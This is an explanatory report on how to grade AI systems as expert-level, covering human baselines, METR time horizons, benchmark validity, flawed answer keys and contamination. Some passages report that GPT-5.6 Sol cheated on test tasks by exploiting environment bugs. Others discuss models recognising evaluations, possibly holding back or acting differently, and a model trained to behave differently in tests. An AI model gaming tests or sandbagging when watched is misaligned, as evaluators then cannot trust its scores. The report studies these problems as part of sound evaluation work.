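A grader can define "skilled" by qualifications, years of work or performance on a trial task, and each definition selects a different group. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible and pays extra for speed or success.

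Such a group can still be slower than the best people. Thomas Kwa, who helped design the measurements, acknowledges in a note for METR (2026) that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish sooner. People who already know a project would also be faster, since METR's recruits start each task with no more background than a new hire. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and drawn from METR's peers. A small sample makes the time estimate for any single task unreliable, and an unusually slow or fast group would shift all the estimates in the same direction.

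Competitions are a cheaper source of people to compare with AI. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest in March 2025 that included a track for AI agents. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams but only in the top 21% of those that had solved something, and both figures fit a place around 830th. With expert level set at the 90th percentile of skilled people, the agent roughly reaches it only if teams that solved nothing count as skilled. Many of those teams may never have played, so the teams that solved at least one challenge are the better comparison.

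The published guidance *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications and scores, the conditions they worked in (including the resources they could use), and any differences from the AI system's test. Developers must justify summarising the two sides differently, for example by comparing the best person's score with the model's average. Those with no human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

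*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three leading developers' spring 2025 reports with this standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggests developers could close many of them just by copying one another's best practices. Three reports on chemistry and biology are a narrow sample, and they are now old.

### How many people a percentile needs

To place a system at the 90th percentile of specialists, a grader has to know which score marks that percentile, and a small sample may include no one from the top tenth. If 10 specialists are chosen at random, the chance that none is in the top tenth is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a system could beat all ten and still fall short of the 90th percentile. Bringing that chance below 5% takes at least 29 specialists.

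Having someone from the top tenth in the sample isn't enough, because the grader can't tell who that is. The natural estimate of the cut-off is the score of the person a tenth of the way down the ranking, and that person's true standing varies from sample to sample:

| Specialists tested | Chance that none is in the top tenth | Person whose score marks the cut-off | That person's true percentile in 90% of samples |
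|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | The best | 74th to 99th |
| 30 | 4% | The third best | 80th to 97th |
| 100 | 0.003% | The tenth best | 85th to 94th |

A system that ties with the best of 10 people from a profession might be ahead of only three-quarters of that profession. OpenAI's standard for spotting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures came from 12 scientists, so a similar uncertainty applies.

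The table also assumes that every specialist was equally likely to be sampled, but the specialists who take part are those who have a free week and want the fee. Doubling the number of volunteers doesn't correct this bias. Sampling ordinary adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes recruiting easier but can't support an expert grade.

### Measuring in hours instead of percentiles

METR's time horizon needs far fewer people because it uses them to measure how long tasks take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

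METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. For most of them, it pays people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

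chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. It should succeed on 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 1 hour. AISI's calculation for hacking tasks also used an 80% success rate.

METR last logged an update to its table in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from the data file as it stood in October, with 95% intervals for the 50% horizon:

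| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model is better depends on how much reliability a user needs. The intervals are wide enough that neither lead is certain.

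The trend in horizons is steadier than any single horizon value. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days with its current tasks and 165 days with an earlier set.

### Where the hours become unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's evaluators were still reporting the same difficulty in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

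The human times are also unreliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take 8 hours or more, METR had measured times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts would narrow the first factor to about 1.6. Tasks often end up among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

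The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes if Barry leaves out the tasks published online. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 just does well on a few optimisation tasks among them.

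The shape of the fitted curve can give a model a worse grade for a better performance. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Cheating did more damage than any of these. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies the tasks ruled out, more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results that METR calculated:

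- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR didn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. The first is the most useful for a grade because stealing the answer doesn't show the skill, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

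A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

A time horizon doesn't give an expert grade either. METR's recruits sometimes fail tasks, and its method leaves those attempts out of the human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, notes that one could in theory measure a person's time horizon too. If the typical professional had a horizon of 10 hours on these tasks and the top tenth had 40, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be Competent on Morris and colleagues' scale, not Expert. Without those human horizons, we can tell that the model is far ahead of one with a 1-hour horizon, but not how it ranks among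 programmers.

### Equipping the machine

METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. If the two sets were the same, a grader could keep adjusting prompts until the model passed the test tasks, and the score would partly measure those adjustments.

The choice of harness may have a small or large effect on results. When METR switched from its own testing software to AISI's, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks and rose from 116 to 119 minutes on the new ones. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. But on ARC-AGI-3, keeping Astra's reasoning between moves made a very large difference.

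Reasoning effort, the amount of step-by-step work a model does before answering, is another setting. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without step-by-step work and put its 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That figure can't be compared with the hours in the table because the tasks differ from METR's. If a grade doesn't state the reasoning setting, it could describe the model with or without step-by-step work.

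Extra attempts help a model less than they would if each attempt were independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds, and only if someone could recognise the successful attempt. By comparison, a model with an independent 50% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time.

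Spending is the hardest condition to equalise, because a model can use thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a problem that a person solves in an afternoon. METR's "expenditure horizon" makes cost part of the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the person is.

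METR tried measuring expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

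### Fair comparisons and best performance

A fair comparison asks whether a system does better than skilled people in similar conditions. A best-performance test asks how much anyone could get the system to do. The two call for different settings:

| Condition | Fair comparison | Best-performance test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The same for people and the system | Any that a capable user could add |
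| Memory | The system keeps its notes and reasoning, as people do | Any software that helps it recall |
| Reasoning effort | A stated setting that customers can choose | The highest available |
| Spending | A limit close to the cost of the people's time | Raised until more money stops helping |
| Attempts | The same number for both | Many, if a user could tell which one worked |
| Prompts | The instructions that people received | Improved on separate practice tasks |

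A claim that a system is at expert level should rest on a comparison that is fair to both the system and the people. A specialist who is paid little and given unfamiliar software may do much worse than at work, and a system could beat that score without matching the specialist's real ability.

A safety threshold should depend on a model's best performance, because a determined attacker won't keep to the grader's spending limit. So developers sometimes give testers special access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding harness.

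The two tests together can sometimes settle a grade. A system isn't an expert if it falls short of ordinary specialists even with every advantage, but it is if it beats the top tenth of them without any. If a system passes only the best-performance test, the grader should withhold the expert grade and publish the score with the testing conditions.

### When a model recognises a test

People in a study also know they are being tested, so a model gains no automatic advantage by recognising a test. Recognition distorts a grade if it changes how the model behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains that a model may behave well because it knows it is in a test, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of skill, a model may similarly hold back, or work harder than it does for ordinary users.

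Models' internal activity differs somewhat between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At the best point in each model, the classifier rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked designed to tempt them.

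Evaluators first look for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a scoring guide for a model's written reasoning that counts even hedged remarks that a situation might be a test. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. A classifier can detect this, but only if the developer allows access to the model's internal activity. Developers also measure recognition differently, so the rates in their reports aren't comparable.

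Evaluators then check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two results. Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. A grader with access to a model's internal activity could run a skill test with and without such an adjustment and compare the scores.

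Outside graders usually lack that access, but they can compare attempts at the same task where the model shows signs of recognising the test with attempts where it doesn't. The task needs to be the same because one that looks artificial may also be unusually easy or hard. If the scores are close, the grade can stand. If they differ widely, the grader can report both or withhold the grade, as one outside evaluator did with an alignment assessment when the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

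## Checking whether a grade predicts performance outside the test

Even if a grader finds enough specialists, tests them under the same conditions as the system and rules out cheating, the score may still be a poor predictor of performance outside the test. An employer who reads "expert in software engineering" expects the system to do good work on new problems. Validation means checking whether a grade justifies such expectations.

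### Three kinds of validity

Graders borrow three ideas from psychological testing. Content validity is how well the tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on other tasks or in real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as the overall question and the other two as evidence that helps answer it.

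AI testing has examples of each kind of failure. A benchmark made only of questions from the AIME mathematics competition would fail on content. The competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, and Bean and colleagues point out that such a benchmark wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

MedCalcBench's designers present it as a test of medical calculation, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated its questions in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* and found that the questions mainly test whether a model can search carefully through the information it receives.

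A high score on one benchmark can fail to predict performance on another, even when both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. A small model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH.

Psychologists also compare tests with one another. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. Epoch AI found that benchmarks in different categories were almost as closely correlated as benchmarks in the same category, which suggests that AI benchmarks may have weak discriminant validity.

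### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Bean and colleagues reviewed how the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

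| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

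The first row overstates how well the benchmarks are defined. The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept. The second row is also too generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want.

The lack of uncertainty estimates matters most when a score is near a cut-off. A system that gets 85% on 200 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 90%. If the expert cut-off is 82%, the score isn't enough to tell whether the system's true success rate meets it.

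These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reread 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before most tests of AI agents on long tasks.

### Wrong answer keys

A test can cover the right material and still have wrong answers in its key. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known example. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors built it because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). HLE has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, each with a single answer that a program or another model can check.

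FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, asked experts to examine the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For 29% of them (± 3.7 points), published research directly contradicted the official answer. HLE's makers estimated the error rate at 18% in their own 2025 check. FutureHouse blamed the incentives given to question-writers.

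Making a test harder by keeping only the questions that a leading model fails can raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, it fails 190 of them. It also fails all 50 faulty ones, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The final test then has 240 questions, of which about 21% are faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

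Errors on this scale can change a grade. Suppose 18% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model never matches them. If it solves 70% of the remaining questions, it scores only 57% and fails a 60% cut-off that it should have passed. Chandra and colleagues ran into the same problem in theoretical physics, where GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in the specialists' solutions.

HLE-Diamond is a later, cleaned version of HLE that its makers produced with help from research communities. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those 272 questions, but its score is still out of 1,000. It would score about 73% if it missed all the image questions and answered the rest correctly.

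Correcting the answer key makes old and new scores hard to compare. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' page for the original *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) with 55.5%. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, and in November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE with tools. The rise could come from better models, a corrected answer key or the tools. Running the older models on the new questions under the same conditions would separate these causes.

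Even with a perfect answer key, HLE would test only part of what an expert does. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* page says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but not the ability to do research independently.

### Leaked and saturated tests

Contamination inflates a score when test tasks, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated GPT-6 Astra's full marks on a public cybersecurity benchmark. Models can also find answers online during a test. HLE's makers checked by hand the questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those that were easy to find online.

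Some benchmark developers keep a private set of questions to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a domain but has memorised the answers to 20% of the public ones. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones. With 50 tasks in each set, chance alone often produces a 10-point gap. With 250 in each, a gap that large would be fairly good evidence of a leak.

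GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was once a standard test for leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September because it had saturated, and gave more weight to hidden test sets to discourage gaming.

A tester can also remove only the easy tasks. CritPt v2, another test in the index, has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. The hard subset separates the leading models better, but an expert cut-off based on people's scores on all 70 problems would no longer apply, so the grader would need new human scores for the remaining 40.

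### Forecasting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method intended to measure what each task requires and predict from that where a system will succeed. They applied it to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

They first rate every question on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is, which helps detect contamination, and how much material it contains. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

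GPT-4o did the rating, using written descriptions of each level. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs closely, with an average agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues then estimate the model's ability on each scale. They plot its success rate against the level a question demands, leaving out questions that demand a higher level on another scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half the questions at level 4.

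This explains the strange results of the small DeepSeek model. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0, far below the model's abilities, while hard OlymMATH questions require about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH questions, but the model scored only 59.1% on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

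Zhou and colleagues train a statistical model to turn the ratings of a new question into a probability of success. They measure its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen question the AI system got right than for a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random forecasts would score 0.5 on average, and perfect forecasts would score 1.

They compared the ratings with two other ways of making forecasts, one based on the words in each question and the other on a language model that they had trained to predict success. These are the averages, with more weight on the more accurate AI systems:

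| Questions to forecast | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of task as in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict performance no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unfamiliar ones, which matter to a validator. The probabilities were also close to actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 for new benchmarks.

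The results are easy to overstate. Microsoft's *ADeLe* page describes them as "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but that figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks (0.882), not the share of forecasts that came true. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of all the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 84.3% accurate with an AUROC of only 0.5.

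The method is weakest for the strongest models, which are the ones graders most need it for. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the study with the same title, AUROC on new benchmarks fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, which reasons at length before answering, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, which doesn't. The researchers think there were too few very hard questions to reveal the limits of the strongest models, and that the 63 kinds of task left many combinations of demands untested. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so forecasting their results would require much harder questions.

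ADeLe also leaves out images, robots and most kinds of navigation. It forecasts performance on benchmark questions, and even a perfect forecast of that wouldn't establish that a system can do a job.

### Test scores and real work

Some trials from 2026 allow a rough comparison between test results and real-world outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 lost money in all five real businesses. A forecast based on the simulated profit would therefore have been wrong. The comparison is far from exact, because the real businesses had much less time and had to find their own customers.

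An automated grade did better in the trials of AI research by Kirgis and colleagues, where AI reviewers and human reviewers both rejected the agents' two papers. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. To learn whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad, researchers would have to test them on papers that human reviewers accepted.

A quality score can also mislead even when it seems reasonable. In the experiment with management consultants, those who used GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations but chose the right brand less often than those who worked without it. A grader who scored only coherence would have ranked the GPT-4 users higher.

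Open-source software allows better comparisons because project maintainers regularly decide whether to accept other people's code. Code can pass every automated test and still change more of the program than necessary or be hard to read. The company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 with maintainers to measure whether a change is good enough to merge. Its 132 tasks combine hidden tests with a list of criteria, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

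A language model applies those criteria, so a FrontierCode score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide. A grader could check it by showing maintainers a sample of the same changes, mixed with changes by human programmers, without revealing who wrote each one.

Such a check would have to distinguish ranking models correctly from predicting how well each one will do. Here are three invented models:

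| Model | Passes automated tests | Maintainers accept the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 40% |

The test ranks the models in the right order, but C passes 90% of the tests and maintainers accept only 40% of its changes. In this example, the acceptance rate is always half the test score minus 5 points, so a new model that passes 80% of the tests should have about 35% of its changes accepted. If maintainers accept only 15%, its developer may have trained it too closely on that kind of test. If maintainers accept only 45% of human specialists' changes, C's 40% is close to specialist performance.

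Other recent tests use realistic work but lack this link to people. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through business projects that would last several weeks. It also runs a version of OpenAI's GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations. Both tests rate AI models against each other, so they can show that one model is better than another but not that either works as well as a professional.

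### Validating "expert in software engineering"

A grader who wants to support this claim could take seven steps:

1. Define the domain. "Software engineering" is too broad for one test, so the grader might start with maintaining existing programs in five common languages, on tasks that take a specialist between one and eight hours. Deciding what to build and keeping a live service running would need separate grades.
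2. Sample hidden tasks. The grader lists recent changes to many projects and draws 300 at random, in proportion to how common each kind of work is. Developers must not see the tasks, and the system must not be able to download the real repairs.
3. Fix the cut-off in advance. The standard could be the 90th percentile of specialists, with the system's whole margin of error above it. If that percentile is 76% and the system gets 80% of the 300 tasks right, its margin of error runs from about 75.5% to 84.5%, so it narrowly misses the grade.
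4. Vary the tasks. The grader rewords requests, renames parts of the program and moves faults to see whether success survives.
5. Predict new results. Before running another 100 tasks, the grader publishes a probability of success for each. If the system solves only 60% of the tasks with a 90% forecast, the grader doesn't yet understand what it can do.
6. Compare with field outcomes. With the maintainers' consent, the system and a group of specialists contribute to the same projects for three months. The grader compares how much of their code the maintainers accept, how long the reviews take and how many faults appear later.
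7. Date the grade. The certificate names the model version, harness, reasoning setting and version of the test, and gives an expiry date.

The fourth step can lower a grade a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its elementary questions into families of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Random errors would explain much of that drop, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each question right will get all four right 89% of the time. With the same 97% chance on each decision, a repair that takes 20 correct decisions would succeed 54% of the time, unless the system noticed and fixed its own mistakes.

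No existing framework takes all seven steps. These ratings reflect what each has published:

| Step | Morris and colleagues | OECD | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues | OpenAI's safety policy | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the domain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample hidden tasks | No | No | Partly | Planned | Partly | No |
| Fix the cut-off in advance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
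| Vary the tasks | No | Partly | Partly | Planned | Partly | Partly |
| Predict new results | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compare with field outcomes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Date the grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | No grades yet | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Zhou and colleagues hid whole benchmarks from their forecasting method, but the AI models may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI gets "partly" for field outcomes because its experts watched Astra break into a real browser and operating system. That is closer to the field than any exercise, but nobody measured how often Astra would succeed across many targets.

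Two graders could complete every step and still disagree. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, such as good work, replacing paid labour or learning efficiently, and argues that more evidence about AI systems won't settle the choice between them. Similarly, one grader may call a system an expert software engineer because it finishes repairs, while another may disagree because it is slow to learn an unfamiliar program. Graders therefore need to choose the definition first and state it on the certificate.

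### Cost and speed

The human comparison is expensive because each specialist has to attempt many tasks. If 30 specialists attempted only ten tasks each, their scores would be very unreliable and more spread out than their real abilities, which would make the 90th percentile look too high. If each attempted 40 three-hour tasks instead, at $150 an hour (the rate METR used in one of its estimates), the specialists would cost 30 × 120 hours × $150 = $540,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or checking the answers.

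The grader can spread that cost over many AI systems, because the specialists don't need to repeat the test for each one. If the grader uses the same human scores for ten systems, the cost is $54,000 each. But every use increases the risk that tasks will leak, and the grader has to replace leaked tasks and collect human scores for the replacements. Forecasting is much cheaper. The earlier version of the ADeLe study reports that training its statistical model for one AI system took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the trained language model.

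A field trial can take longer than the gap between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a three-month trial of the older model would have finished after its replacement came out. The result would still be useful if the grader also used the trial to check how well the test predicts field performance. Once trials of several models have shown how test scores relate to accepted code, the grader can give a new model a provisional grade within days, then confirm or withdraw it after a field trial. The relationship may change as developers train models on similar tasks, so the grader would have to keep running trials.

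How long people can wait for a field trial depends on how they use the grade. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should act before the trial, since the trial itself might be dangerous. An employer can usually start with a provisional grade, give the system work that is easy to check and undo, and record how much of it staff have to redo.
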